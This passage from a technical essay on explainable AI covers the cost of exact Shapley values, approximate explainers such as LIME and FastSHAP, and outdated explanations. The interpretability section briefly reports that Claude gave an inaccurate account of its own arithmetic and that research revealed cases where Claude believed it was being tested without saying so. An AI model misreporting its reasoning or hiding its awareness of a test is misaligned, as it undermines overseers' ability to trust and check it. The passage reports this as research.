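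The second explanation should add new information, perhaps at a different level of detail, and repeat little of the first. But the two need enough in common for the reader to connect them. Xuan and colleagues express the amount that explanation Y adds to explanation X as:

IG(Y, X) = H(Y) − I(X; Y)

H(Y) is the amount of intelligible information in Y, and I(X; Y) is the amount it shares with X. They suggest that H could depend on factors such as length and the number of features but give no formula, so designers cannot yet use the measure to calculate which pair is best. They also leave user tests to future work. Those tests will need to measure cognitive load, because people who saw two kinds of explanation in Anderson and colleagues' strategy game reported more time pressure.

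In the email filter, users might read "the sender and the link add 40 each" as a rule. A complementary explanation could prevent this by adding that the score would be 20 if the sender were known, and also 20 if there were no link. Users would then see that either change alone would be enough, and could add the supplier to the known senders without changing the influence of links. These two what-if statements would support that correction on their own, so replacing the original explanation with them would work as well as adding them to it.

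## What an exact explanation costs to compute

The computational argument begins with the claim that faithful explanations take a lot of computation. Teso and colleagues support this claim with a paper on SHAP, a way of scoring features. SHAP scores are Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a way to divide what a group earns among its members. In SHAP, the features are the members and the model's output is what they earn.

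### Shapley values for the email filter

A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution to the output over all possible orders of adding the features. The email that scored 90 has an unknown sender, a link and the word "invoice". The calculation starts from a reference email with none of these, which scores 10, and adds them one at a time. If the link is added before the sender, it raises the score from 10 to 20 and contributes 10. If it is added after the sender, it raises the score from 20 to 90 and contributes 70.

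Three features have six possible orders, and the link comes before the sender in three of them. The link's Shapley value is therefore (3 × 10 + 3 × 70) / 6 = 40. The sender's value is also 40, and "invoice" gets 0 because it never changes the score.

Many orders lead to the same comparison, so the usual formula groups them by which features are already present:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

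Here n is the number of features, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present. The sum covers every set S that does not contain feature i. The fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. For the link, the sum has four terms.

| Features already present | Share of orders | Score without link | Score with link | Link's contribution |
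|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| "Invoice" | 1/6 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Unknown sender | 1/6 | 20 | 90 | 70 |
| "Invoice" and unknown sender | 1/3 | 20 | 90 | 70 |

Multiplying each contribution by its share and adding up the results gives 40 again.

### How the work grows with the number of features

The table uses the scores for all eight sets of features, which are also enough to calculate the values for the sender and "invoice". Each additional feature doubles the number of sets. If the model takes one millisecond per output, the total times are as follows.

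| Features | Sets of features | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 0.008 seconds |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 second |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 17 minutes |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 12 days |

A thousand computers working in parallel would cut the 12 days to about 18 minutes, but ten more features would cancel the gain. These times are for a single reference email, and averaging over 100 would take 100 times as long.

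The exact calculation takes little computation when there are few features. *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (2026) uses Shapley values to divide the gap between a forecast and the actual result among three contributors. The calculation needs eight quantities and took no more than one or two seconds in tests, partly because producing the forecast had already generated the most demanding model outputs.

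A designer can often choose how many features to score. If each pixel counts as a feature, a photograph of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, and the number of sets of features has more than 3,000 digits. If the explainer divides the photograph into ten patches instead, it needs only 1,024 model outputs. The patch scores are still exact, but they don't distinguish the wolf from the snow where both fall in the same patch.

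### Models with a fast exact method

For some models, there is a faster way to calculate Shapley values than going through every set of features. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A method that takes n³ steps for n features needs 27,000 steps for 30 features, while going through every set takes about a billion.

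Other problems seem to have no such method. Splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with the same total may take a long search, although anyone can quickly check a proposed split by adding up each group. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a program can quickly check a proposed solution. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. A #P-hard ("sharp P") problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP, such as the number of ways to split the list. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for an NP-hard or #P-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

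Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that when features are statistically independent, calculating SHAP scores is as hard as calculating the model's expected output, which is its average output over all possible inputs, weighted by how likely each input is. Half of the proof is short because the SHAP scores for an input add up to the model's output for that input minus its expected output. Subtracting the sum of the scores from the model's output therefore gives the expected output.

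The other half shows how to get the scores from expected outputs. The Shapley formula gives the same weight to all sets of the same size, so a program needs only the total contribution for each size. For the link, the totals are 10 when no other feature is present, 80 when one is (10 with "invoice" plus 70 with the sender) and 70 when both are. The program can find these totals without listing the sets. It imagines that each of the other features is present with probability q, and calculates the link's expected contribution for several values of q. For q = 0, 1/2 and 2/3, the answers are 10, 40 and 50. If the unknown totals are t₀, t₁ and t₂, then:

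t₀ = 10

(t₀ + t₁ + t₂) / 4 = 40

(t₀ + 2t₁ + 4t₂) / 9 = 50

Solving the equations gives 10, 80 and 70. This method saves no computation with three features, but with 30 it takes 60 expected outputs per feature, or 1,800 in all, instead of a billion ordinary outputs.

The method is fast only if the expected output is quick to calculate. For linear regression, which outputs a weighted sum of the features, the expected output is the output for the average input. For a decision tree, the program multiplies the output at the end of each path by the probability of following that path, then adds up the products. If a model adds up the outputs of many trees, the program can do this for each tree separately.

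Logistic regression passes a weighted sum through an S-shaped curve to turn it into a probability. Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that calculating the model's expected output is #P-hard, because a fast method could also count the ways to split a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums. Computing SHAP scores is therefore #P-hard too, both for logistic regression and for neural networks that use the same curve.

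Although logistic regression is one of the simplest models in common use, this result gives the computational argument only limited support. The calculation is hard only because of the logistic curve, which converts the model's weighted sum into a probability. SHAP scores for the sum itself take almost no time to compute, and a higher sum always means a higher probability. A designer can therefore explain the sum instead of the probability and still show users which features counted for or against a classification.

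The same division appears in other models. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) covers models that add up a separate curve for each feature, like the house-price models in the COGAM study. For many of these models, exact SHAP takes polynomial time when they predict a number but is intractable when they predict a class. Exact scores for groups of decision trees are also easier to compute when the trees' outputs are added up than when the trees take a majority vote. In the music recommender from Kulesza and colleagues' experiment, 100 trees voted on each song, so scores would be easier to compute for the share of trees in favour than for whether they reached a majority.

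*On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2023) identifies a large class of yes-or-no classifiers whose SHAP scores can be computed exactly and quickly. These classifiers are circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates with two properties. No two inputs to an AND gate depend on the same feature, so a program can multiply their probabilities. No two inputs to an OR gate are true at the same time, so it can add them. Decision trees with yes-or-no features belong to this class. If a circuit may lack either property, computing the scores exactly is #P-hard.

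A list of rules can lack the second property. Suppose a filter marks an email as spam if it has an unknown sender and a link, or if it has an attachment and the word "invoice". An email can match both rules. Arenas and colleagues proved that computing exact SHAP scores is intractable in general for rule lists like this, even when each rule has at most two conditions. Under widely believed assumptions, no fast randomised method reliably comes within any chosen percentage of the correct score either. For rule lists without negative conditions, they also proved there is no fast way even to tell which of two features has the higher score.

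Yet such a list may be easy to read, and it describes the classifier soundly and completely. Its SHAP scores are hard to calculate because they summarise how the rules interact across all possible emails. A user who wants to know why the filter caught one email only needs to see which rules that email matched.

### What counts as a missing feature

The Shapley formula requires the model's output when some features are missing, but most models need a value for every feature. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways to supply the missing values. Baseline SHAP takes them from a fixed reference input, as in the calculation above. Interventional SHAP draws them from a range of inputs, regardless of the features that are present. Conditional SHAP averages only over inputs that match on the features that are present.

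These definitions can give very different scores. Suppose the user has received ten emails. Five came from known senders and had no link, three came from known senders and had a link, and two came from unknown senders and had both a link and the word "invoice". For an email with all three features, the exact scores are:

| Type of SHAP | "Invoice" | Unknown sender | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 40 | 40 |
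| Interventional | 0 | 41 | 20 |
| Conditional | 27.3 | 27.3 | 6.3 |

The filter ignores "invoice", but conditional SHAP gives the word as much credit as the sender because the word helps predict the score. Both emails that contained "invoice" scored 90, while the average for all ten was 29.

The definition also affects how much computation an exact explanation takes. In this table, "fast" means that a polynomial-time method exists, and "hard" means that, under standard assumptions, no such method works for every model in the class.

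| Model | Baseline | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, decision trees and sums of trees | Fast | Fast | Fast if features are independent, but hard for data in general |
| Groups of trees that classify by vote | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Neural networks | Hard | Hard | Hard |

For the models in the top row, the fast methods for baseline and interventional scores work even when features depend on one another through hidden states. Marzouk and colleagues conclude that, for such data, these scores are strictly easier to calculate than conditional ones.

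This helps reconcile two findings about TreeSHAP, a popular program for explaining decision trees. Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that conditional scores are #P-hard to compute when a dataset is used as the distribution, even for a model that only returns the value of one feature. They concluded that no correction to TreeSHAP could make it calculate those scores exactly in polynomial time. But Marzouk and colleagues point out that TreeSHAP typically calculates interventional scores, which it does in polynomial time.

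Exact SHAP scores are hard to compute for neural networks, even with baseline SHAP, which uses only one reference input. Marzouk and colleagues prove this using a voting problem. In a committee where three members have 26 votes each, a fourth has 21, and a proposal needs 51 to pass, the fourth member never affects the result. Any two of the others can pass a proposal without them, while the fourth and one other have only 47 votes. Finding out whether a member of a large committee ever matters is known to be hard. A neural network can reproduce the committee's decisions, and a member's SHAP score then shows whether they matter, so a fast way to calculate the score would also be a fast way to solve the voting problem.

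Researchers are still working out which models allow exact explanations to be computed efficiently. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) analyses how much parallel computing can speed up SHAP and gives more detailed limits for particular families of neural networks.

### What worst-case hardness implies for one model

These theorems imply that, if the standard assumptions are right, no method will stay fast for every logistic regression or every neural network as the models grow. A particular model may still be easy to explain. For example, a logistic regression with 1,000 features may give 990 of them a weight of zero. With a single reference input, those 990 features all score zero, and the program needs only 1,024 model outputs to score the other ten.

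A program may also be able to convert a model into a form that makes exact explanations easier to compute. Arenas and colleagues cite a study that converted binary neural networks into tractable circuits and then calculated SHAP scores efficiently. The conversion cannot always be quick, because the theorems rule out an efficient general method, but a designer only needs it to work for the model in use.

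A tractable problem can still take too long for interactive use. With 1,000 features, the method based on expected outputs needs to compute two million expected outputs. At one millisecond each, that would take about 33 minutes, though more direct methods may be faster. The theorems therefore do not establish whether an exact explanation will be ready before the user's next correction, because that depends on the size of the model and the time each expected output takes.

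### Exact scores are not always faithful explanations

Teso and colleagues treat the amount of computation exact SHAP requires as evidence of how much computation faithfulness requires. But an exact SHAP score is only the correct value of an average that SHAP defines, and it may not accurately describe how the model reached its output.

In the ten-email example, a user who sees that "invoice" has a conditional score of 27.3 points will reasonably conclude that the filter responds to the word and will mark it as irrelevant. The correction would be wasted because the filter does not use the word. More computing time would not have prevented this, since the score is already exact. The same number would be informative to someone who wanted to know which features predict a high score, regardless of what the filter uses.

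Baseline SHAP correctly gives "invoice" a score of 0, but its exact scores for the sender and the link are the same 40 each, which misleads anyone who reads them as an additive rule. Like fidelity, SHAP depends only on a model's outputs, so it cannot distinguish between processes that always produce the same outputs.

The exact calculation also discards information. For the email filter, the program computes scores for all eight combinations of features, which together describe the filter completely, and then reduces them to three numbers. Showing the user all eight scores would be more faithful and require no more computation. With 20 features, there would be about a million combinations, too many for anyone to read, so the reason for summarising them would be to avoid cognitive overload.

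Computation time still matters to designers who have decided to use SHAP. Estimating SHAP values adds error to whatever is misleading about their definition, and users cannot tell the two apart. But the hardness theorems cover only one kind of summary, so they do not prove that every faithful explanation is slow to compute.

### Tracing the computation of a language model

Explaining how a model reached its output, rather than how the output varies with the input, requires describing what happens inside the model. This is especially difficult for large language models, which perform billions of calculations for every word they write. Asking the model is easier, but its answer may be wrong. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives the example of adding 36 and 59. Inside the company's model Claude, one path estimated the total while another worked out the last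 digit. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the method taught in schools of carrying the 1.

Researchers found the two paths with a method called circuit tracing, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe in detail in *Circuit Tracing*. It works roughly as follows.

1. The researchers train a replacement for some of the model's internal components. It consists of up to 30 million units, only a few of which are active at a time, and many of these correspond to concepts that people recognise.
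2. For a single prompt, they correct the replacement's errors so that its output matches the original model's exactly. They also hold fixed the model's attention patterns, which determine how it moves information between words.
3. A program calculates how much each active unit contributes to later ones. The contribution is the unit's activity multiplied by the strength of the connection. The result is a graph that leads from the words of the prompt to the output.
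4. The program removes the units and connections that matter least.
5. A person examines the remaining units, groups similar ones and traces the main paths.
6. The researchers change some of the units' activity in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

In one example, a small model had to complete the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group" after being given the N. The graph shows three main paths from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to the output "DAG".

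Even for short prompts, the full graph can have millions of connections. Removing the least important parts typically reduces the number of units tenfold and the behaviour explained by 20%. The smaller graph often still has hundreds of units and tens of thousands of connections. Training the replacement also takes a lot of compute, although researchers can reuse it for many prompts.

Anthropic reported in March 2025 that the method captured only "a fraction" of Claude's total computation, even on short, simple prompts, but did not give a percentage. The 20% lost from the graph is a share of what the graph explained before the program reduced it, not of the model's total computation. Ameisen and colleagues also tested their largest replacement for the small model without corrections for individual prompts. It predicted the same next word or word fragment as the original in 50% of a set of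 test cases. This measures how often the outputs matched, not how much of the computation the researchers had explained.

The corrections in step 2 make the replacement's outputs match the original model's, but the replacement may still compute them differently. Ameisen and colleagues found that the tests in step 6 generally agreed with their graphs, with some deviations. The graphs did not explain why the model moved information from one word to another. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later extended the method to attention patterns.

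Understanding a graph took a person a few hours, even for a prompt of only tens of words. At three hours each, explaining the 20 examples that participants labelled for each model in Ghai and colleagues' study would take 60 hours. Software has since made the graphs easier to produce. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) presents an open tool that finds and displays them, tested on models with up to 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. But the hours Anthropic reported were for understanding the graphs, so faster computers alone would not remove them. The computational and cognitive arguments are hard to separate here, because much of the work of a faithful explanation is making sense of it. Anthropic suggested that AI might eventually help with this.

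Explaining everything has since become a less central aim. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team had historically aimed at "fully understanding" the mechanisms of neural networks, but its priorities had shifted substantially over the past year. The team now focuses more on research that could help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's reasons include a growing need to investigate misbehaviour and to monitor models that increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering, which it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

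In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers can study a network's own neurons directly, without first training a replacement. In preliminary checks of one language model, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neurons had one main job, counting positive and negative activity separately. If this working hypothesis is right, researchers could avoid the computation in step 1 and the errors that a replacement introduces, but they would still have to work out how the neurons combined to produce a particular answer.

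Anthropic has also developed a quicker way to read a model's internal activity. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe another's activity in ordinary text, and a third to reconstruct the activity from the description. The descriptions became more informative during training and helped reveal cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but did not say so. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not explicitly reward faithfulness, so the researchers checked the descriptions' apparent findings with independent methods.

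## Quick approximate explanations and their errors

Interactive systems avoid delay by using faster, less faithful explanation methods. How much faithfulness they lose depends on where a method's errors come from. Errors from random sampling shrink if the program has more time. Errors from fitting a simple formula to a complicated model, or from explaining a model that has since changed, remain however long the program runs.

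### Sampling the orders

A program can estimate a feature's Shapley value from a random sample of orders instead of all of them. It shuffles the features, adds them to the reference input one at a time and records how much each one changes the output. It then repeats this with new orders and averages the results:

φᵢ ≈ (1/m) Σ [v(Sₖ ∪ {i}) − v(Sₖ)]

Here m is the number of orders, Sₖ is the set of features before feature i in the k-th order, and v has the same meaning as in the exact formula.

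In the email that scored 90, the sender contributes 10 if it comes before the link and 70 if it comes after. The two cases are equally likely, and each figure is 30 away from the true average of 40. The standard error, or typical size of the estimate's error, is therefore 30/√m after m sampled orders, so halving it takes four times as many orders. It is 10 points after 9 orders, 3 after 100 and 1 after 900.

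Sampling still needs far less computation than the exact method. With 30 features, each order takes 29 new model outputs. At one millisecond per output, 100 orders take about three seconds, while computing the outputs for all possible sets of features takes 12 days.

Even a modest error can change what the user does. Suppose they want to move the new supplier's invoice out of the spam folder, and the explainer samples nine orders. The contributions in each order add up to 80, so if the sender's score is too high, the link's is too low by the same amount. Because nine is odd, the two scores always differ by at least 6.7 points. In half of runs the link gets the higher score, which could lead the user to reduce the influence of links instead of adding the supplier to the known senders. The ranking may also reverse in the next round, and the user could mistake this for an effect of their correction.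 A designer can reduce the risk by displaying the standard error, which the program can estimate from the contributions already recorded.

Sampling each order together with its reverse also helps, because the sender then comes before the link in one and after it in the other. For this filter, a single pair gives the sender and the link exactly 40 each. Models with more complicated interactions need more pairs.

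KernelSHAP, a widely used program, samples sets of features instead of orders. It looks for the scores that minimise:

Σ w(S) [v(S) − v(∅) − Σ φᵢ]²

The inner sum covers the features in S, and ∅ is the set with no features. The weight w(S) is largest for sets that contain very few features or nearly all of them. The scores must also add up to the total change in the output.

For the email filter, the best compromise is again a score of 40 each for the sender and the link. More sampling would not bring these scores closer to the filter's real behaviour, because they use a sum to describe an interaction between the two.

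### Fitting a simple model around one prediction

LIME, the explainer CAIPI uses, also fits a sum, but only to the model's behaviour near one input. Marco Ribeiro and others introduced it in 2016. It works in three steps.

1. Perturb: the program makes random versions of the input with some words or image patches removed, and gets the model's output for each.
2. Weight: it gives more weight to versions that are closer to the original.
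3. Fit: it finds the weighted sum of features that best matches the outputs, usually allowing only a few features.

The fitted weights, which are the explanation, depend on how quickly the weighting in step 2 falls off as features are removed. If the program uses all four combinations of sender and link and halves a version's weight for each missing feature, the sender and the link get 50 each. With equal weighting they get 40 each, and as the weighting concentrates on the versions closest to the original, both approach 70. Users rarely see this setting, so they cannot know how far the number for a feature reflects removing only that feature from the original, rather than its average effect across all the versions.

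Repeated runs can give different results because the versions are drawn at random. Suppose a run uses only the original email, which scores 90, a version without the link (20) and a version without the sender (20). The only sum that fits all three scores gives each feature 70. If another run draws a version with neither feature (10) instead of the one without the sender, the link still gets 70 but the sender gets only 10. Real programs draw many more versions, which reduces the differences, but *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) still describes LIME as sensitive to sampling noise.

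If LIME highlights the snow in one run of CAIPI and misses it in the next, whether the user corrects the model depends partly on chance.

### Whether more time buys more faithfulness

A surrogate can also imitate the whole model, for example as a list of rules. *Explainability Solution Space* (Mestre, Albert and colleagues, 2026) considers this option for a bank's fraud detector, which adds up the outputs of 250 decision trees. The bank allows 200 milliseconds to prepare the data, score a card payment and explain the result. Mestre and colleagues rated each method's properties from 1 to 5 and combined the ratings into a measure of usefulness to regulators, users and developers.

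| Method | Usefulness | Fidelity | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted rules | 3.90 | 4 | Offline only |
| SHAP for decision trees | 3.82 | 5 | Under 50 ms |
| Counterfactual explanations | 3.80 | 4 | About 100 ms |
| LIME | 3.56 | 4 | About 80 ms |
| Similar past payments | 3.52 | 3 | About 60 ms |

Extracted rules ranked first for usefulness, but Mestre and colleagues excluded them from the live system as too slow and recommended extracting them weekly for audits. This reason is odd for a model that stays fixed between updates, because only extracting the rules is slow, and applying them to a payment takes almost no time. The objection would make more sense in interactive training, where every correction could require new rules.

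The bank could meet the time limit without accepting a less faithful method. SHAP had the highest fidelity rating and the shortest time, because SHAP values can be computed quickly and exactly for decision trees. The table is a reasoned judgement and not an experiment, since the ratings come from a literature review and the times are typical figures.

Measurements on heartbeat recordings fit the computational argument better. *GRAIL* (2026) presents a method that took 12.2 seconds per explanation and scored 0.831 for faithfulness. Eight quicker methods took between 0.02 and 2.7 seconds, and none scored above 0.66.

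But running time alone did not explain the gap. One of the quicker methods scored 0.649 in 0.02 seconds, while another scored 0.624 in 2.7 seconds. A slower version of GRAIL took 40 seconds and scored only 0.723. The scores also depend on how the tester replaces the parts of a recording that the test removes. In a separate comparison, GRAIL's default version scored 0.662 with realistic generated replacements and −0.092 with neutral values.

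### Training a second model to explain the first

An amortised method does most of its computation in advance by training a second model, the explainer, which then produces all the scores for a new input in one step. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) trained the explainer in *FastSHAP* as follows.

1. The program picks an input and a random set of its features.
2. The explainer produces a score for every feature.
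3. The program adds up the scores for the features in the set and compares the total with how much those features change the original model's output.
4. It adjusts the explainer to reduce the squared difference, and repeats the process with other inputs and sets.

This is the same target as KernelSHAP's, so the program never has to calculate an exact score. Jethani and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible explainer would learn the exact Shapley values if it had enough data. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) applies another approach to text classifiers, calculating reliable scores slowly for a set of examples and then training the explainer to reproduce them.

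Explaining 1,000 small photographs took 0.04 minutes with FastSHAP and 454 minutes with KernelSHAP, or about 27 seconds per photograph. But training FastSHAP took 694 minutes, so it saves time only after about 1,530 explanations. On a second set of photographs, training was quicker and KernelSHAP was slower, so FastSHAP saved time after about 135 explanations. Participants in Ghai and colleagues' study labelled only 20 examples for each model, far too few to justify training an explainer for one session.

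On three datasets with 12 to 96 features, KernelSHAP needed between 1,200 and 2,000 model outputs to match FastSHAP's accuracy. Sampling feature orders needed 300 to 1,000, and pairing each order with its reverse needed 200 to 500. For a model that takes one millisecond per output, the best sampling method would match FastSHAP's accuracy in half a second or less, with no training. Amortised methods such as FastSHAP are most valuable when each output takes much longer.

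An approximation's error is hardest to check when there are too many features to calculate exact scores. Jethani and colleagues faced this problem with photographs divided into 196 patches, so they instead tested how each method's top-ranked patches affected classification accuracy. Removing FastSHAP's top patches reduced accuracy more than removing KernelSHAP's, so the faster method did better on this test. When only the top patches remained, a version of KernelSHAP that treated missing patches as FastSHAP does performed best.

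Sampling and amortised explanation also produce different kinds of error. If users run a sampling method twice and get different scores, they can see that the scores are uncertain. A trained explainer gives the same scores for the same input every time, even if they are wrong.

*Amortised Post-Hoc Explanation with Exact Preservation for Dynamic Graph Anomaly Detectors* (Nekka, Seba and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods for explaining why a program flagged an interaction in a network as unusual. Its faithfulness score combines versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Its stability score measures how much the ranking of the evidence stays the same when the input changes slightly.

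| Method | Time per explanation | Faithfulness | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0 ms | 0.201 | 0.002 |
| Sensitivity to small changes in the input | 1.79 ms | 0.340 | 0.405 |
| Separate search for each case | 178 ms | 0.383 | 0.538 |
| Trained explainer | 0.66 ms | 0.286 | 0.913 |

Nekka and colleagues conclude that the slow search is more faithful and the trained explainer more stable. But the explainer's faithfulness varied so much between three training runs that, by their own rule, the two methods tie on faithfulness. The explainer was better at identifying when the important evidence appeared, and the search did worse at this than choosing a time at random.

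The quick sensitivity method needed no training and did better than the trained explainer on both faithfulness and timing. It took about a millisecond longer, which no user would notice. But its explanations were much less stable, and Nekka and colleagues tested only one detector on one dataset.

### KONTOGRAPH and a measure that measured nothing

Amortised explanation is well suited to fast payments. EU rules require banks to complete instant euro transfers within ten seconds, so banks can no longer wait until night to check these transfers for money laundering. *KONTOGRAPH* (Abolfadl, 2026) describes a system for these payments with a self-imposed target of making 99% of decisions within 200 milliseconds. The work uses about 1.56 million simulated payments.

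One of the system's detectors treats accounts as points in a network and payments as connections between them. To explain a suspicious payment, a search removes related payments and measures how the detector's score changes. The search took a median of 576 milliseconds per case, almost three times the limit for the whole decision. Abolfadl therefore ran it offline and trained a second model to reproduce its results. The second model took 2.38 milliseconds per case.

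Abolfadl argues that anyone who uses quick approximate explanations should publish how much fidelity they lose. Abolfadl compared the trained explainer with the search on 57 cases. The overlap between their lists of the five most important payments (the number on both lists divided by the number on at least one) was 0.904, where 1 means the lists contain the same payments. The correlation between their rankings was −0.038, or almost no relationship.

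Both figures are meaningless because they mainly reflect the number of candidates. The median case had only one related payment to choose from, so both lists had to contain it, and the overlap would be 1 even if the explainer had learned nothing. Correlation is undefined for a ranking of one item, and the program recorded 0 in such cases. Many of the highest scores went to payments to new recipients, which had almost no history to use as evidence.

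Abolfadl reports this as a null result and recommends publishing the number of candidates with any such comparison. KONTOGRAPH therefore shows that an explainer can be 241 times faster than a search, but not how much faithfulness is lost. Even a valid comparison would have measured only how well the explainer agrees with the search, and an explainer that agreed perfectly would repeat the search's mistakes.

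The system also produces counterfactual statements, for example that the score would fall below the threshold without two particular payments. An investigator can check this by running the detector once without them. In the email filter, two model outputs are enough to show that the link matters, which is a sound but incomplete explanation. They take about two milliseconds at the rate used earlier. A program with little time may therefore have to explain less, but it does not have to approximate.

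The text must still match what the program found. An early version of KONTOGRAPH used the same template for every counterfactual, including those about general indicators rather than particular payments. For these, the draft report presented zero related payments as evidence for the alert. Abolfadl corrected the template.

### When a correction makes the explainer out of date

Most of these tests involve a model that stays the same while the explainer is in use, but in interactive learning the model changes when a user corrects it. Sampling methods and LIME use the current model's outputs, so their explanations are up to date even if imprecise. An explainer trained beforehand describes the model as it was before the correction.

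Suppose the user's correction completely removes the influence of links from the email filter. The email now scores 20, and the correct Shapley values are 10 for the sender and 0 for both the link and the word "invoice". The old explainer still gives the sender and the link 40 each, so the user will think the system ignored the correction and may make it again.

FastSHAP has an optional step that makes the scores add up to the model's actual change in output by dividing any difference equally among the features. Here the scores total 80 but should total 10, so the step subtracts 23.3 from each of the three. This leaves the sender and the link with 16.7 each and "invoice" with −23.3. The total is now correct, so checking it would not reveal that the explainer is out of date. But the link still gets as much credit as the sender, and "invoice" now seems to count against spam.

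In an extreme test, Nekka and colleagues reset their detector's internal weights to random values. The trained explainer still produced structured rankings, which had a correlation of 0.27 with its rankings for the original detector. The rankings changed because the explainer uses some of the detector's internal activity, but they also depended on the explainer's own training. A user could therefore see an orderly explanation of a detector that no longer works.

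Stability can hide an explanation's errors. Sengupta and colleagues propose a reliability score of 1/(1 + d), where d is the average change in an explanation after a small disturbance, such as noise in the input or a minor update to the model. They acknowledge that an explainer that always gives the same scores gets a perfect 1. In one test, the features chosen by such an explainer were useless for prediction. Features chosen by a method that responded to the model explained 87% of the variation in the outcome, but that method scored only 0.21 for stability over time.

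Sengupta and colleagues want explanations to change little when the model's predictions change little. That is reasonable for routine retraining but can be wrong after a user's correction. If the wolf classifier switches from the snow to the shape of the ears, its labels for most photographs may stay the same. But a faithful explanation should change completely, because the correction was meant to change the model's reasons.

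### Keeping explanations up to date

There is some evidence that an explainer can keep up with a changing model. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) trained one alongside an agent learning a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind. This version had only 8 features and 53 states, so they could calculate exact scores for comparison.

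When Beechey and Şimşek updated the explainer once or twice for each update to the agent, the explainer's errors rose sharply while the agent was improving quickly. With 10 or 50 updates, the errors stayed fairly low throughout. If the two kinds of update take about the same computation, keeping the explainer accurate takes at least several times as much computation as training the agent. The errors were largest when the agent changed most, so in interactive learning the explainer may be least reliable just after an effective correction. This is an inference, because their study used automatic training without user corrections. The small changes that Amershi and colleagues recommend for interactive systems would make it easier to keep an explainer accurate.

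Another approach is to update the scores themselves. Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2023), in *iSAGE*, estimate how much each feature contributes to a model's overall accuracy while the model learns from a stream of data. For each new example, they sample one order of the features and combine the result with the previous estimate:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × latest contribution

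A small α reduces random variation but makes the estimate slower to respond. If a feature's true score falls from 40 to 0 and α is 0.1, the estimate will still average about 14 after ten examples. Even so, in Muschalik and colleagues' tests with frequent changes, the estimates had an average squared error of 0.038. Recalculating the scores from a window of 1,000 recent examples gave an error of 0.420, partly because the window still contained examples from before each change, and required 20 times as many model outputs.

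This method suits a continuous stream of data better than a session with a few dozen corrections. It also describes the whole model, whereas a user correcting the prediction for one email needs an explanation of that prediction. For individual predictions, *Change Detection for Local Explainability in Evolving Data Streams* (2022) recommends detecting when a model has changed, because a program would otherwise have to keep recalculating explanations to be sure they were valid. An interactive system can already detect when the user makes a correction, but not which explanations the correction affects.

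Some newer methods avoid retraining. Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, use a network trained in advance on many tables of data, which adapts to a new table by reading examples from it. It was the most accurate method in most of their tests. In the rest, it was only slightly worse than the best method and took a fraction of the time. A program could in principle give such a network the corrected model's outputs and get new explanations without further training.

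*ExplainerPFN* (2026) estimates scores from a table of inputs and predictions, without running the model on any other inputs. It is useful when nobody has access to the model, but it can only describe patterns in the data. Like conditional SHAP, it might therefore credit the word "invoice" even though the filter doesn't use it.

### Explaining what a correction changed

Even an up-to-date explanation may not tell users whether their correction worked. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) points out that such explanations can show how a system reasons now, but not how its reasoning has changed since the last update. *Delta-Audit* (2025) addresses this by subtracting a model's old feature scores from its new ones.

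Subtracting the score before a correction from the score after it combines the errors of both explanations. If each score comes from nine random orders and has a standard error of 10, the difference has a standard error of about 14, which could hide the effect of a small correction or suggest an effect that did not happen. Using the same orders before and after the correction reduces this problem without requiring extra model outputs. The difference will then be exactly zero if the filter has not changed, and part of the sampling error will usually cancel out if it has.

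## What waiting does to the people using a system

Slow computation supports the computational argument only if it makes users wait repeatedly and the waiting drives them away. Teso and colleagues cite no evidence for either of these steps, the second and third in the argument. Researchers have studied waiting since the 1960s, but mostly with systems that do not provide explanations.

### The thresholds of 0.1, 1 and 10 seconds

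Designers often work with three limits on response time. A response within about 0.1 seconds feels immediate, and one within about 1 second does not interrupt the user's train of thought. After about 10 seconds, attention drifts. Battle, Crouser and colleagues (2019), in *The Role of Latency and Task Complexity in Predicting Visual Search Behavior*, trace this research to Miller, who in 1968 proposed response times for 17 kinds of task. In 1984, Shneiderman gave 0.1 seconds as the maximum response time for interactive systems. Card, Robertson and Mackinlay reached the same figure in 1991 from research on perception, and Nielsen later popularised it.

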